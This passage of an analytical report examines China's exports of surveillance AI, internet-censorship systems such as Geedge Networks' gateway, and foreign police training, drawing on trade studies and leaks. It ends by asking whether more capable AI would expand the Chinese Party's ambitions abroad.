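China exports a lot of almost everything, so a long list of surveillance deals might show only that it is a big exporter. To allow for this, Beraja and colleagues compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in other frontier technologies, such as robotics and genomics. They checked whether each pair of countries traded in each technology at all, and adjusted for the countries' economic size and the distance between them.

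They first find that China has a comparative advantage in surveillance AI. Most countries are much less likely to sell a given partner surveillance AI than other frontier products. The gap between the two likelihoods, surveillance AI minus other products, was 47.4 percentage points higher for China than for the rest of the world. The rest of the world is a low baseline, though, because only 33 of the 100 largest economies exported any surveillance AI. The United States came second, more than ten points behind China.

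The comparison with other technologies is also rough. International trade statistics have no category for AI, and the AI data come from press releases and news reports. For the other technologies, the economists used trade categories that include steam turbines and radioactive materials, shipments of which customs officials record routinely.

The second finding is about the buyers. The economists called a country a strong democracy if it scored at least 7 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10, and grouped all the others together as weak democracies and autocracies. The raw averages give a mixed picture:

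| Seller | Deals per strong democracy | Deals per weak democracy or autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI as autocracies and weak democracies. China made slightly more deals with the average autocracy or weak democracy than with the average strong democracy, but the difference is less than one deal per country over 14 years. It supplied about 26% of the deals in autocracies and weak democracies and 9% in strong democracies, and other countries supplied the rest.

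China's tilt toward selling surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies looks larger after adjusting for wealth, because these countries tend to be poorer and buy less. Relative to its other frontier exports, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to one of them than to a strong democracy, though the margin of error is wide, from about 2 to 42 points. The American figure was close to zero, and no other country had a tilt as large as China's. None of China's other frontier exports showed the same pattern.

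The paper also reports that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI from any country, but only relative to other products. Its estimates imply that, after the same adjustments, these countries were about as likely as strong democracies to import surveillance AI and less likely to import other products.

Third, when unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the country's chance of a surveillance AI deal with China in the same year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. The economists found no similar rise in strong democracies, or in purchases of American surveillance AI or China's other frontier technologies. Imports of Chinese weapons, however, followed a similar pattern.

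This is good evidence that some governments want the technology for political control, but it is less precise than the economists' work on police inside China. The estimates are barely statistically significant, and the lowest falls short of the usual standard. The measure of unrest includes events as mild as demands and expressions of disapproval. Annual data also cannot show whether a government signed a deal before or after that year's protests, and large police systems often take many months to plan and finance.

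Autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest saw a larger decline in the quality of their elections, measured for example by whether the opposition could run and whether the media were biased. This does not show that the technology caused the decline. A ruler who is afraid of losing power may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time, and would probably have harassed the opposition without them. The economists who found this pattern suggest that the purchases and the decline may both result from a government's move towards tighter control.

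They also found that only one of 21 countries with above-median imports of this kind became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 countries with lower imports. The difference is only four countries, and it may exist because governments determined to stay in power imported more.

### Why governments buy

Many buyers say they want to reduce crime. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, found that at least 80 countries had adopted a complete Chinese police platform since 2008. Her count left out cities that had only bought some Chinese cameras. Huawei claimed to serve more than 100 countries and regions but refused to give her a list. Countries were more likely to adopt a Chinese platform if they had high crime rates or were strategically important to China.

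Greitens found that a country's level of democracy made little difference to whether it adopted a complete Chinese platform. The adopters included France and Germany as well as Laos and Saudi Arabia. Beraja and colleagues found a tilt toward autocracies, but they counted a much wider range of deals and compared them with trade in other goods. Both results are consistent with China selling to all kinds of governments and doing somewhat better among autocracies than its competitors do.

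Greitens points out that the buyer is often a mayor, a provincial governor or a local head of public safety, who may know little about foreign policy. These officials want less crime, more tourists and results before the next election, and a ready-made Chinese system is quick to install. A high crime rate does not make a purchase harmless, because a government can use the same cameras to catch robbers and to follow its opponents.

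If buyers' demand explains most of the trade, the sales are better evidence about the buyers than about the Party. A president facing protests has reason to want facial recognition whether or not Beijing recommends it. China's willingness to sell to him does show that its leaders care little about how he uses it. That indifference should worry people in his country, but it is almost the opposite of wanting to decide how other countries are governed.

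*China's Surveillance Ecosystem* (2022), from the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, argues that governments buy Chinese tools for local aims, but that Beijing's promotion of its technology also shapes what they adopt.

### Why companies sell

Chinese companies have a commercial reason to sell abroad. Police contracts at home give them income and access to government video for training their software. Beraja and colleagues found that companies that won such contracts became more likely to export. Chinese companies also have few strong competitors. Brookings (2022), a think tank, notes that few countries have leading companies in this market.

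Price competition at home may also push Chinese companies to sell abroad. Greitens, Kardon and Waltz (2025), in *A New World Cop on the Beat?*, report that Chinese security companies have looked for profits overseas while industry leaders worry about price wars at home. Such a company will sell to almost anyone who pays. This fits the raw figures, in which China's deals are split fairly evenly between strong democracies and other countries.

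Profit explains the tilt towards autocracies less well. American companies' withdrawal from those markets probably explains little of it, because China's sales had a similar, somewhat smaller tilt before 2018, when the first American company in the trade data restricted sales of this kind. Only three of the 23 (IBM, Microsoft and Google) have done so. Chinese products may suit autocracies better because companies developed many of them for police dealing with unrest. There is little sign that China wins deals by charging less. Where the price is known, the median Chinese deal was worth $22.5 million and the median deal from elsewhere $21.5 million, though the data do not show how much equipment each buyer got.

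When a company sells surveillance systems abroad for profit, the sale can give the Party new ways to control other countries, but it isn't evidence that the Party wants to do so. A police force that depends on a Chinese supplier for repairs and updates has a reason not to offend Beijing. Greitens notes that under a 2017 Chinese law, any user data a Chinese company could reach abroad would also be available to the Chinese government. Officials in the Philippines and Malta have said that their own people would manage the data, but nobody has published a systematic count of the contracts that require this.

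### Loans and technical standards

The Chinese government also promotes these sales, and its role is the best evidence about the Party's aims. During Xi Jinping's visit to the Philippines in November 2018, the two governments agreed on a 12,000-camera surveillance system that Huawei would help build. The state-owned Export-Import Bank of China was to lend 19.11 billion pesos of the 20.31 billion peso cost, or about 94%. The Philippine government wanted the system to cut crime by 15%.

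State banks and agencies in the United States and Germany also finance their companies' exports, so a loan like this is not strong evidence of a political plan. Chinese money does not seem to explain the general pattern either. Beraja and colleagues found that countries receiving more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, and that aid did not explain why sales were skewed towards autocracies. They could not test whether the Chinese government subsidises particular sales in less visible ways.

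Feldstein noted that more than half of the countries using Chinese surveillance AI had joined the Belt and Road Initiative. But most of the world's countries have joined it, so this overlap is not surprising.

According to a 2019 *Financial Times* report that Greitens cites, Chinese companies had made the only proposals for surveillance technology standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, since 2016, and the agency had approved half of them. A company gains if an international standard matches its existing products, so profit is enough to explain the proposals. But the Chinese government coordinates much of its companies' work on standards, and it may also hope to make its way of policing seem normal.

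### Police training

China trains foreign police as well as equipping them. *China's Foreign Police Training* (Greitens, Kardon and Waltz, 2025) documents 863 training events for 138 countries between 2000 and 2025. It verifies that 12,024 officers took part and estimates a total of just over 20,000. Xi promised in 2017 to train 20,000 in five years, so either China has fallen well short of its promises or it keeps much of the training quiet. An instructor at the Xinjiang Police College has recommended confidentiality rules because "anti-China forces" might exploit sensitive topics. Legal Daily (2026), a state newspaper, reports that China trained foreign officers more than 3,000 times in the past year.

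A typical course is a few weeks of lectures at a Chinese police college for 10 to 30 officers. Most of the known subjects are ordinary. The researchers counted 172 courses on crime, more than half of them about drugs, and 53 (6%) on public order and protecting governments or leaders. The count of 53 is probably too low, because 246 courses had vague subjects such as "capacity building". Another 65 covered security and protection, including how to build safe city systems. Speakers from the Chinese equipment maker ZTE taught at seminars on these systems in 2022 and 2023, so training can also help sell equipment.

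Some of the training directly helps governments control their people. China taught sniper shooting and riot control to Cuba's Black Berets, a special force that has suppressed dissent. It also trained hundreds of members of the Central African Republic's presidential guard. A 2024 course for Pakistani police covered the "preventive counter-terrorism struggle in Xinjiang and its effectiveness". In Solomon Islands, Chinese officers spent 190 days promoting the Fengqiao experience, a Mao-era model in which residents help to police their own communities.

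The courses that Chinese police colleges run for foreign officers are much better evidence of political aims than camera sales are. The colleges do not run them for profit, and the subjects include methods the Party uses to prevent opposition at home. Trainees also regularly receive a book of Xi's speeches.

China's aims may still be limited. Greitens and colleagues list motives including protecting Chinese projects and citizens abroad, controlling Chinese people overseas, gaining prestige and competing with the United States for influence. The training is most concentrated in neighbouring regions, where a friendly police force is most useful to China. Central Asian countries have received more courses on counterterrorism than on any other subject, which fits China's long-standing fear that Uyghur separatists might find shelter there.

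China's formal police agreements are even more ordinary. In *China's Police and Security Cooperation Agreements*, Zhuang, Greitens and Waltz (2026) found 205 agreements with 74 countries since 2006. The most common topics were cross-border crime, drugs and terrorism, which Beijing defines broadly enough to include some peaceful dissent. But a country that signs an agreement about drug smuggling is not adopting China's political system. Even the United States has signed several of these agreements, on subjects such as drugs and illegal immigration.

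### The Lianyungang forum

China combines police diplomacy, training and sales at a yearly forum in the eastern port of Lianyungang. The police ministry started the forum with 12 European and Asian countries in 2015 to help protect Belt and Road projects. It relaunched the forum in 2022 as a global event linked to Xi's Global Security Initiative. At the 2024 forum, 45 Chinese companies showed surveillance, forensic and other police technology. The organisers invited more than 2,100 people from 139 countries, regions and international organisations to the September 2026 forum, according to Li and Zhu (2026) of Xinhua, the state news agency. The programme included a third technology exhibition and a proposal for cooperation on public security standards.

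Chinese officials' remarks to their guests reveal more than the size of the event. Dong and Zhu (2026), also of Xinhua, report that the police minister, Wang Xiaohong, told his Vietnamese counterpart that China wanted to work with Vietnam, another one-party communist state, to protect "political security", meaning the ruling party's hold on power. Wang promised firm support for domestic stability in Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021. He spoke to the minister from Papua New Guinea, a democracy, only about police cooperation and better relations.

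The Party therefore tries to influence how some other countries are governed, by helping friendly governments stay in power. People who want to remove those governments have reason to fear this. But China seems to be supporting existing rulers. The sales and training data do not show it trying to turn democracies into one-party states, and it cooperates with elected governments on much the same terms.

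The motive could be defensive, because governments that feel secure and grateful can protect Chinese investments, return exiles and support Beijing when others criticise its human rights record. But a Party that wanted to lead a worldwide bloc of autocracies would do many of the same things, so the training is not evidence for one aim over the other.

### Would people judge other sellers the same way?

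Feldstein's index covers sellers from many countries. In 2019 he found AI surveillance in 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies supplied it in 63 countries and American companies in 32. Of the advanced democracies, 51% used AI surveillance, compared with 37% of closed autocracies. A 2022 update found AI and big-data surveillance in 97 of 179 countries. The market has therefore grown well beyond the governments that want to copy China.

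In the trade data, China had 158 deals for smart city technology, the category that includes safe city systems, and Germany came second with 124. Most people would assume that German companies make good equipment and want to sell it, not that Germany wants to control other countries. It is natural to start with the same assumption about Chinese companies, although China's tilt towards autocracies and the police ministry's involvement are reasons to look for further motives.

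When autocracies and weak democracies bought American surveillance AI in years of high unrest, the quality of their elections tended to fall by about as much as among buyers of Chinese technology, though the American estimate is less certain. The American trade looks more benign because the United States sold mostly to strong democracies. If the decline among China's buyers showed that Beijing wanted to spread dictatorship, the decline among America's would suggest the same about Washington. A better explanation is that governments tightening control buy surveillance tools wherever they can.

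Israel's surveillance exports are a closer match for the political side of China's trade. The Israeli company NSO sold Pegasus, software that secretly takes over phones, to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. Israel's defence ministry had to approve the exports, and critics accuse the government of using them to win diplomatic favours. If they are right, Israel used surveillance technology to gain influence abroad, yet hardly anyone takes this as a sign that it wants to dominate the world.

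A proponent of the argument could reply that Germany and Israel do not govern their own citizens as China does, so the same sale means something different when China makes it. If so, the conclusion about AI depends mainly on China's repression at home, and the sales are not independent evidence for it.

The best comparison for China's training of foreign police is the Cold War, when the United States, the Soviet Union and East Germany all gave friendly governments extensive help with internal security. Congress ended the main American programme in the 1970s after critics linked it to torture. The programme was good evidence that Washington wanted anti-communist governments to survive, including some brutal ones. East Germany gave such help although it was never in a position to dominate even the Eastern bloc.

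## What happens in the countries that buy them?

A surveillance system could help China dominate the country that buys it by keeping a friendly ruler in power, giving Beijing access to the country's data, or making the government too dependent on its Chinese supplier to refuse Beijing anything. Any of these could happen even if the supplier only wanted to make money. Most of the evidence comes from investigative journalists and leaked company files, so it focuses on the worst cases and largely leaves out sales that had little effect.

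### Help against the opposition

In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on their opponents. In Uganda the technicians reportedly helped a government surveillance unit break into opposition leader Bobi Wine's WhatsApp group, and the authorities then arrested him and dozens of his supporters. The spyware came from an Israeli company, according to The Chronicle's *Huawei technicians help governments in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents*. In Zambia the technicians reportedly helped the government get into critics' phones and Facebook pages.

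An extract in Nexa Center's *Huawei Technicians Helped African Governments Spy on Political Opponents* (2019) shows that the newspaper relied on senior security officials who had worked with the technicians. Huawei replied that it had "never been engaged in 'hacking' activities". South China Morning Post's *Huawei denies helping governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents* reports that both governments also denied the story. Zambia's denial is hard to reconcile with an earlier Facebook post by its ruling party. The China Project's *Huawei helps African governments spy on opponents* (2019) quotes the post, which boasted that police working with "Chinese experts at Huawei" had tracked down four bloggers.

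The Journal found no evidence that Huawei's staff in Africa were spying for Beijing. If its account is right, the technicians were helping a customer, and the two governments were using Huawei for their own ends. Their help did not guarantee that either ruler would stay in power. Zambia's ruling party lost the 2021 election. Yoweri Museveni remained president of Uganda, but he had ruled since 1986, long before Huawei's technicians could have helped him.

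Ecuador's ECU-911 is an emergency system with thousands of cameras, which Huawei and a Chinese state-owned electronics company, CEIEC, began building in 2011 with Chinese loans. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the footage also went to the country's intelligence agency, which had a record of following and intimidating opponents of Rafael Correa while he was president. Police had too few people to watch all the footage, and robberies took place in front of the cameras. Correa's successor, Lenín Moreno, fell out with him and replaced the agency, but his government kept using the system.

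Few studies measure what changes after the equipment arrives. Gagliardone (2020), in a paper for the South African Institute of International Affairs, examined trends in Chinese support for African communications, along with country case studies. He found that more Chinese financing had not led to more authoritarianism, or to wider adoption of a supposed Chinese model of the internet. This is useful evidence against the idea that the equipment turns democracies into dictatorships. But harm to a few hundred activists could easily fail to show up in national trends, and the paper predates most of what is known about Chinese filtering systems abroad.

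In March 2026, researchers at the Institute of Development Studies in Britain reported on smart city surveillance in 11 African countries. They found that governments had often bought the systems for public safety and then used them against political opponents, peaceful dissidents and human rights activists, according to the South China Morning Post. The researchers blamed weak laws and oversight. Chinese companies had supplied all 11 countries, so the study can't show whether governments with other suppliers, or none, behaved better.

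Beraja and colleagues found a decline in elections among buyers of Chinese surveillance AI, but this evidence has a similar weakness, because the decline also appeared among buyers of American systems. Some rulers clearly use Chinese equipment against their opponents, but it is unclear whether many of them would have lost power without it.

The effect on crime is just as uncertain. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46% in 2015 in the parts of Kenya its system covered. In a 2019 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin compared this claim with Kenyan police figures. The police had recorded a smaller fall in Nairobi, and by 2017 reported crime there was higher than before the installation. These figures give little support to Huawei's claim, but they don't prove that the system failed, because cameras can lead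 people to report more crimes.

### A Great Firewall for sale

The most detailed evidence about a Chinese system abroad is about internet filters. In September 2025 a group of journalists and campaigners published findings from more than 100,000 leaked documents belonging to Geedge Networks, a Chinese company founded in 2018. Its chief scientist, Fang Binxing, is known as the father of the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites in China. Geedge works closely with MESA Lab, a research group at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences.

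Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, is installed in the data centres of internet and phone companies and inspects their traffic. When someone opens an encrypted website, their phone usually sends the site's name in readable form before the encryption begins. The gateway can read the name, check it against a list and cut the connection. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the name, so the gateway looks instead for the addresses of known VPN servers and for patterns typical of VPN traffic. It can also link traffic to a subscriber and use the nearest mobile mast to locate them. Most of this is matching traffic against lists and known patterns, which doesn't require advanced AI.

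InterSecLab, a digital forensics group that analysed the leak, found contracts with four governments and with a fifth it could not identify.

| Buyer | Who ran the system or gave the orders | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Not clear; the government denies any cooperation | Products listed for a national centre and 17 other cities in October 2020 |
| Ethiopia | The state cyber security and intelligence agency | More than 30 sites |
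| Pakistan | The telecommunications regulator | Replaced a Canadian company's system in 2023 |
| Myanmar | The military government's cyber security centre | 26 data centres of 13 companies |

Kazakhstan's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence called the reports false, according to Loginov's *Kazakhstan*. The leaked list of installations is strong evidence that they are true, and Amnesty International found shipping records that appear to support the list. The government had wanted such powers before Geedge existed. In 2015, Kazakhstan's state-backed internet provider announced that every user would have to install a certificate that would have let the state read encrypted traffic. Google, Mozilla and Apple resisted a second attempt in 2019, according to The Diplomat's *Did Kazakhstan Import a Commercialized Version of China's Great Firewall?* (2025).

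The governments that buy these tools decide what to block. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) describes an interface through which a government's staff choose which VPNs to allow or block, while Geedge updates the software from China. In Ethiopia, the government asked to have Facebook, YouTube, Telegram and TikTok blocked. TikTok belongs to a Chinese company, so Beijing is unlikely to have chosen it as a target. The government also had engineers replace an Amharic word on an independent news outlet's Facebook page with something harmless.

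These details come from Lantern's *Ethiopia*, a set of summaries of the leaked files. Lantern makes software for getting round censorship, so it is not neutral, but many of its entries are about Geedge's failures. At some Ethiopian gateways the equipment received no more than 40% of the traffic it was supposed to inspect, because the rest took other routes. At busy times it lost about 30% of its records. During one three-and-a-half-hour period, Psiphon, an anti-censorship tool the government was trying to block, still accounted for 14% of the data passing through. At another point the system misidentified Google as Psiphon and blocked it.

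In Myanmar, Geedge gave the military government a list of 55 apps to block first, including the messaging app Signal. *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025), a report by the covert activist group Justice For Myanmar, says Geedge's system covers the traffic of 33.4 million internet users and could help soldiers find, arrest and kill opponents. Tong and Cai note that there is no direct evidence yet that anyone has used it to target particular people.

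The danger is still real, because Myanmar's rulers have already used ordinary phone records in this way. Justice For Myanmar cites leaked documents indicating that the local subsidiary of Telenor, a Norwegian company, handed over customers' data or blocked their phones in 1,300 cases after the 2021 coup. The group links such data to the arrest of two democracy activists whom the government later executed. The government did not need a Chinese filter to find its opponents, but a better filter may help it find more of them.

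*Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib et al., 2026) measured what some of the buyers block. It tested 6.9 million working website addresses from the leak, 25 times each, from inside several countries, and also tested a standard list of the million most popular sites. Pakistan blocked 19,406 of the popular sites (1.9%) and Myanmar blocked 1,713 (0.2%). The tests could not show which equipment did the blocking, but the tenfold gap shows how much two customers of the same company can differ in what they block. Pakistan's first filter, in 2018, was meant to find "immoral" material, and the regulator still gives morality as one of its reasons for blocking.

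### Can Beijing see the data?

InterSecLab also found that Geedge's employees manage clients' systems remotely from China and that the company shared data about clients' internet users with students at MESA Lab, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). Sheffey and colleagues found support for part of this in MESA Lab's own software files, which included long lists of websites labelled with Geedge's code for Ethiopia. The lists appear to come from taps on the Ethiopian network. They show which sites people there visited, but not who visited them.

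China's access to these systems may differ between countries. Justice For Myanmar says the network connecting Myanmar's data centres to the military's two command centres is "likely completely isolated from the internet", which would make it hard for anyone in China to watch the traffic live. But Geedge's technicians worked on site, and the company's files included detailed maps of the equipment in each data centre. A foreign intelligence service would find such maps useful even without subscriber data.

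Data from at least one buyer reached a Chinese state laboratory, but whether it went further is unknown. Tong and Cai note that the leak contains no explicit instructions from the state, although they regard the line between Geedge and the laboratory as mostly bureaucratic. Chinese law would let the government demand the data, and its intelligence agencies are very likely interested in a neighbour's internet traffic.

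The best-known allegation of this kind concerns the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China built as a gift. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that from 2012 to 2017 the building's servers had sent their contents to Shanghai every night between midnight and 2 a.m. It cited several unnamed sources inside the organisation and said technicians had later found hidden microphones. China's ambassador to the African Union called the report absurd, and the head of the organisation's commission also rejected it. Huawei, which had supplied equipment, denied any involvement.

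Nobody has published the network logs, so the claim remains unproven. African officials had a reason to avoid a quarrel with a major donor, which makes their denial weaker evidence. In 2020 Reuters reported a second allegation, that suspected Chinese hackers had been stealing footage from the building's security cameras. This allegation came from an internal memo and involved a break-in rather than a supplier's secret back door.

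Hacking gives Beijing access even to countries that buy nothing from China, though selling equipment may make spying easier and less noticeable. Eurasianet (2024) reports on an earlier leak from a Chinese hacking contractor. A Kazakh cyber security group concluded from the leak that at least one team of hackers had full access to critical systems at Kazakhstan's telecoms operators for more than two years.

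A buyer may also hand over data as part of the deal. In 2018 Zimbabwe agreed to work with CloudWalk, a facial recognition company from Guangzhou, on a national system. Press reports said the government would send Zimbabweans' facial images to China, where CloudWalk wanted to train its software to recognise darker-skinned faces. There is little public evidence that CloudWalk built the system or received the images, though commentators often cite the agreement as though the exchange had happened. If CloudWalk had received the images, the first result would have been a better product for it to sell.

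Geedge similarly collects data of value to the Chinese state. As Tong and Cai explain, it combines the addresses of VPN servers found in all its client countries into a shared database. If Ethiopia discovers a server, Myanmar can block it soon afterwards, and presumably so can China. This makes censorship more effective in every participating country without requiring any of them to take orders from Beijing.

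### Can a supplier turn it off?

Geedge's customers need the company to keep their filters working. VPN providers change their servers constantly, so a block list without updates soon becomes useless. Myanmar's contract came with three years of free updates and repairs, after which the ministry was expected to buy a support package that included two resident engineers. Global Voices reports that Geedge also uses a licensing tool to limit how long clients can use its software.

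The tool comes from a subsidiary of the French company Thales. Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025) says Geedge's machines in Pakistan will not run without it, though Thales denies that the software depends on its product. In Ethiopia, Geedge extended several licences to the end of 2091. Lantern reads this as a commitment lasting decades, but it also means Geedge gave up the chance to threaten to let those licences expire.

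A threat to withdraw support would frighten a ruler more than it would harm his country. The equipment in Ethiopia has a safety mechanism that can let traffic through uninspected when the filter fails, so if Geedge stopped maintaining it, Ethiopians would probably find it easier to read banned websites. Sabotage would be more serious, because an engineer with remote access might be able to block a whole country's traffic. But doing so even once would give every other customer a reason to remove the equipment.

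When a foreign supplier leaves, a government can find another, as Pakistan did. Its first national filter used technology from Sandvine, a Canadian company that pulled out in 2023 under pressure from American sanctions. Pakistan replaced it with Geedge's system the same year, at first reusing some of Sandvine's hardware. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) found that the new filter also uses American and French components. A separate system, which can monitor the calls and messages of more than four million people at once, comes mainly from German and Emirati companies.

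A government that can buy from several countries is hard to blackmail. Pakistan could replace Sandvine because a Chinese company was willing to sell. But a government that Western companies refuse to supply might struggle to replace a Chinese supplier, so export bans could make repressive governments more dependent on China. Myanmar's military already buys most of its weapons from Chinese companies, so the internet filter adds only a little to Beijing's influence there.

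Loans and basic networks may create more dependence than surveillance equipment does. Several African countries rely on China as their main technology provider and main funder of large digital projects, according to TechCentral. Replacing a national phone network is much harder than replacing a filter. But borrowers can still reduce their dependence on China. Ecuador had Chinese cameras, Chinese loans and years of oil sales pledged to China, but in January 2021 Moreno's government signed an agreement with an American development agency to refinance part of the debt. It also reportedly agreed to keep Chinese companies out of its telecoms networks.

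Of the three ways exports could serve domination, helping rulers against their opponents is the best documented. The evidence is strong in Ethiopia and Myanmar and fairly strong in Zambia, though nobody has shown that Chinese equipment kept a government in power. Geedge and a state laboratory are documented as having had access to buyers' data, and it is plausible that others did too. Buyers do depend on their suppliers for technical support, but there is no known case of China threatening to cut off a surveillance system to make a government do something it had refused to do.

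A successful threat of this kind would be the clearest sign of Chinese control. In the cases known so far, the buying governments have chosen their own targets, sometimes against Chinese companies' interests, and have replaced suppliers or changed sides when it suited them. The people who have lost power over their lives are mostly citizens of the buying countries, and they lost it to their own governments.

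## Would more capable AI change what the record predicts?

The Party built its record with cameras, databases and early language models, but the question here is how it would use far more capable AI. Past behaviour is a good guide only while the conditions behind it last, and advanced AI could change several of them. The Party still relies on millions of people to carry out its orders, faces rivals with powerful armies, and fears revolt. If these conditions have restrained it, it would go further than its record suggests once AI removed them.

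### Orders without people

Amodei argues that today's autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be because they need people to carry out their orders, and people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". A government that could use machines instead of people to watch and shoot would escape those limits. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei made a similar point about democracies, warning that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse.

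History partly supports this. The Soviet hardliners' coup of August 1991 collapsed after an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. In China, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the Tiananmen protesters in 1989. Wang Yongzhi, who ran a county in southern Xinjiang, released more than 7,000 people from its camps on his own authority, according to leaked files that the New York Times published in 2019. But the Party punished and replaced both men and continued both crackdowns. Individual acts of conscience have done little to limit Chinese repression. Using machines instead of people would probably matter most in a crisis, when many soldiers might refuse orders at once.

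The need for people also limits what a government can do abroad. Conquering and holding a country takes soldiers who will risk their lives, and many Chinese soldiers have no siblings. Drones would let any government that had them fight a war with fewer soldiers at risk. Amodei worries about democracies too, because AI tools need so few operators that a government could bypass the usual safeguards. Risking fewer soldiers would make war more tempting only to a government that saw something to gain from it, so the argument about enforcers still needs separate evidence of what the Party wants.

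Chinese dominance would also require a large lead in AI. Amodei accepts that other countries could defend themselves if they had comparable AI, but he worries that each generation of AI will help to build the next, so a leader could pull away from the rest. He doubts that nuclear weapons would then protect countries that had fallen behind, because AI might locate their submarines, or subvert a country through surveillance and propaganda without giving it a clear moment to retaliate. If no power pulled ahead, he thinks the world could still divide into "autocratic spheres", in which each power represses its own people. The Party would then be very hard to remove, but China would not dominate other countries.

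### Do a country's aims grow with its power?

The United States is the usual example of a rising power whose ambitions grew. Little in its record up to 1890 suggested that it would build an overseas empire. But in 1895 it intervened in a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana, and told Britain that the United States was "practically sovereign on this continent". Three years later it fought Spain, took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines, and annexed Hawaii.

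Zakaria (1999), in *From Wealth to Power*, asks why the United States took so long to expand abroad when it had been growing rich for decades. He examined 54 opportunities to expand between 1865 and 1908. Of these, 22 came before 1889, and the United States passed up many of them. According to a review by FEE, an American free-market think tank, Zakaria argues that the central government was too weak to use the country's wealth abroad, because Congress overshadowed the president and state and local governments collected more revenue than the national government did.

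In Zakaria's theory, a weak central government limits a country's aims abroad, but China's is already strong. Advanced AI could make the state richer still and reduce its need to persuade or pay people. According to the theory, China's aims should then grow. But the theory would predict the same for the United States, and it does not depend on whether a government represses its people.

One country's history is also a weak basis for a forecast. West Germany and Japan grew rich after 1945 without seeking empires, though both had just lost a war and relied on American protection. Since 1990, China's economy has grown more than tenfold, and China has pressed its old territorial claims much harder, but it has added few new ones and none far from its borders. This is mildly reassuring, although a decisive lead in AI would be a much more sudden gain in power than any China has experienced.

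### If the Party no longer feared its people

Fear of revolt has sometimes made China more accommodating, because it gave up land in return for neighbours' help against rebels. *Peace through Insecurity* (Chiozza and Goemans, 2003), a statistical study of leaders in other countries, found that those in trouble at home were less likely to start foreign crises, contrary to the popular idea that such leaders start them to distract the public.

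Their data cover 1,505 leaders of 162 countries from 1919 to 1992, with one entry for each year a leader held office. After dropping incomplete entries, they had 7,776. Each entry records whether the leader lost office and whether the leader started an international crisis by threatening or using force.

A leader with a weak hold on power might avoid a crisis, and a crisis might bring a leader down, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. The researchers therefore first estimated each leader's risk of losing office from facts such as the leader's age and how long leaders of that country usually last. They then tested whether this estimated risk predicted who would start a crisis. The method works only if age and the usual length of tenure do not affect crises in any other way, which is plausible but hard to prove.

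The table gives their estimates of a leader's chance of starting a crisis in any one year.

| Type of government | Low risk of losing office | Median risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Mixed | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Democracy | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| In turmoil | 5.1% | 3.1% | 1.8% |

Autocrats who were secure in office were about three times as likely to start a crisis in a given year as insecure ones. If those yearly chances stayed the same for 20 years, 39% of secure autocrats would start at least one crisis, compared with 14% of insecure ones. Democratic leaders started fewer crises overall, which Chiozza and Goemans attribute to these leaders' greater risk of losing office. After accounting for that risk, they found that democrats were no more peaceful than autocrats.

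This supports the fear that a leader whom nobody could remove would be more dangerous to other countries. The study also found that risking a crisis made leaders more likely to lose office. Among autocrats at peace, those most likely to start a crisis had a 13% chance of losing office in a given year, compared with 2% for those least likely to. AI that protected a leader from being removed would therefore take away one reason for caution.

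The result may not apply well to China. The data end in 1992 and come mostly from states much weaker than today's China. They also measure the danger to an individual leader, whereas surveillance of the public protects the Party as a whole. Since Mao's death, Chinese leaders have been removed by colleagues rather than by crowds. Xi Jinping abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and may already be about as secure as a leader can be, so AI might add little to his security unless he also used it to watch his colleagues. Most international crises also involve much smaller stakes than world domination.

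One argument is that a Party that AI had made safe from revolt would compromise less and take more risks, because it would need less help from its neighbours and could survive a failed war. This assumes that fear of revolt has been an important restraint and that China wants things it would fight for without that fear. Both assumptions seem true of Taiwan and the South China Sea, but nobody has shown that China wants anything in distant countries enough to fight for it.

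In the second case, the Party would have less reason to interfere abroad. It pursues exiles largely because it fears their influence in China. If no speech in Paris could start a protest in Chengdu, silencing the speaker would matter less. This assumes that the Party acts mainly from fear and that its leaders would realise they were safe. They might not realise it, because officials whose careers depend on finding threats will keep reporting them.

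The Party could also fear foreign AI more than it fears its own citizens. Amodei wants democracies to use AI to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he raises the possibility that people will no longer be able to accept autocracy. A Chinese leader who read this would have good reason to feel threatened, even without unrest at home.

The first line of reasoning has better evidence, both from China's border settlements and from Chiozza and Goemans. But the two are compatible, since a secure Party might lose interest in some of its exiles and still put more pressure on Taiwan.

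### The problem of false alarms

Advanced AI may not make the Party safe. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that any system for predicting who is dangerous needs a threshold. If the police set it low, they catch more real opponents but also accuse more innocent people, who may become angry enough to oppose the government. If they set it high, they miss real opponents.

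Opponents are also rare, so false alarms can far outnumber correct identifications. Suppose 100 people in a city of one million are organising protests. A system that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 99 organisers and about 10,000 other people, so only about one in 100 of those flagged will be an organiser.

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is true only if the error rate stays the same, and better models might reduce it.

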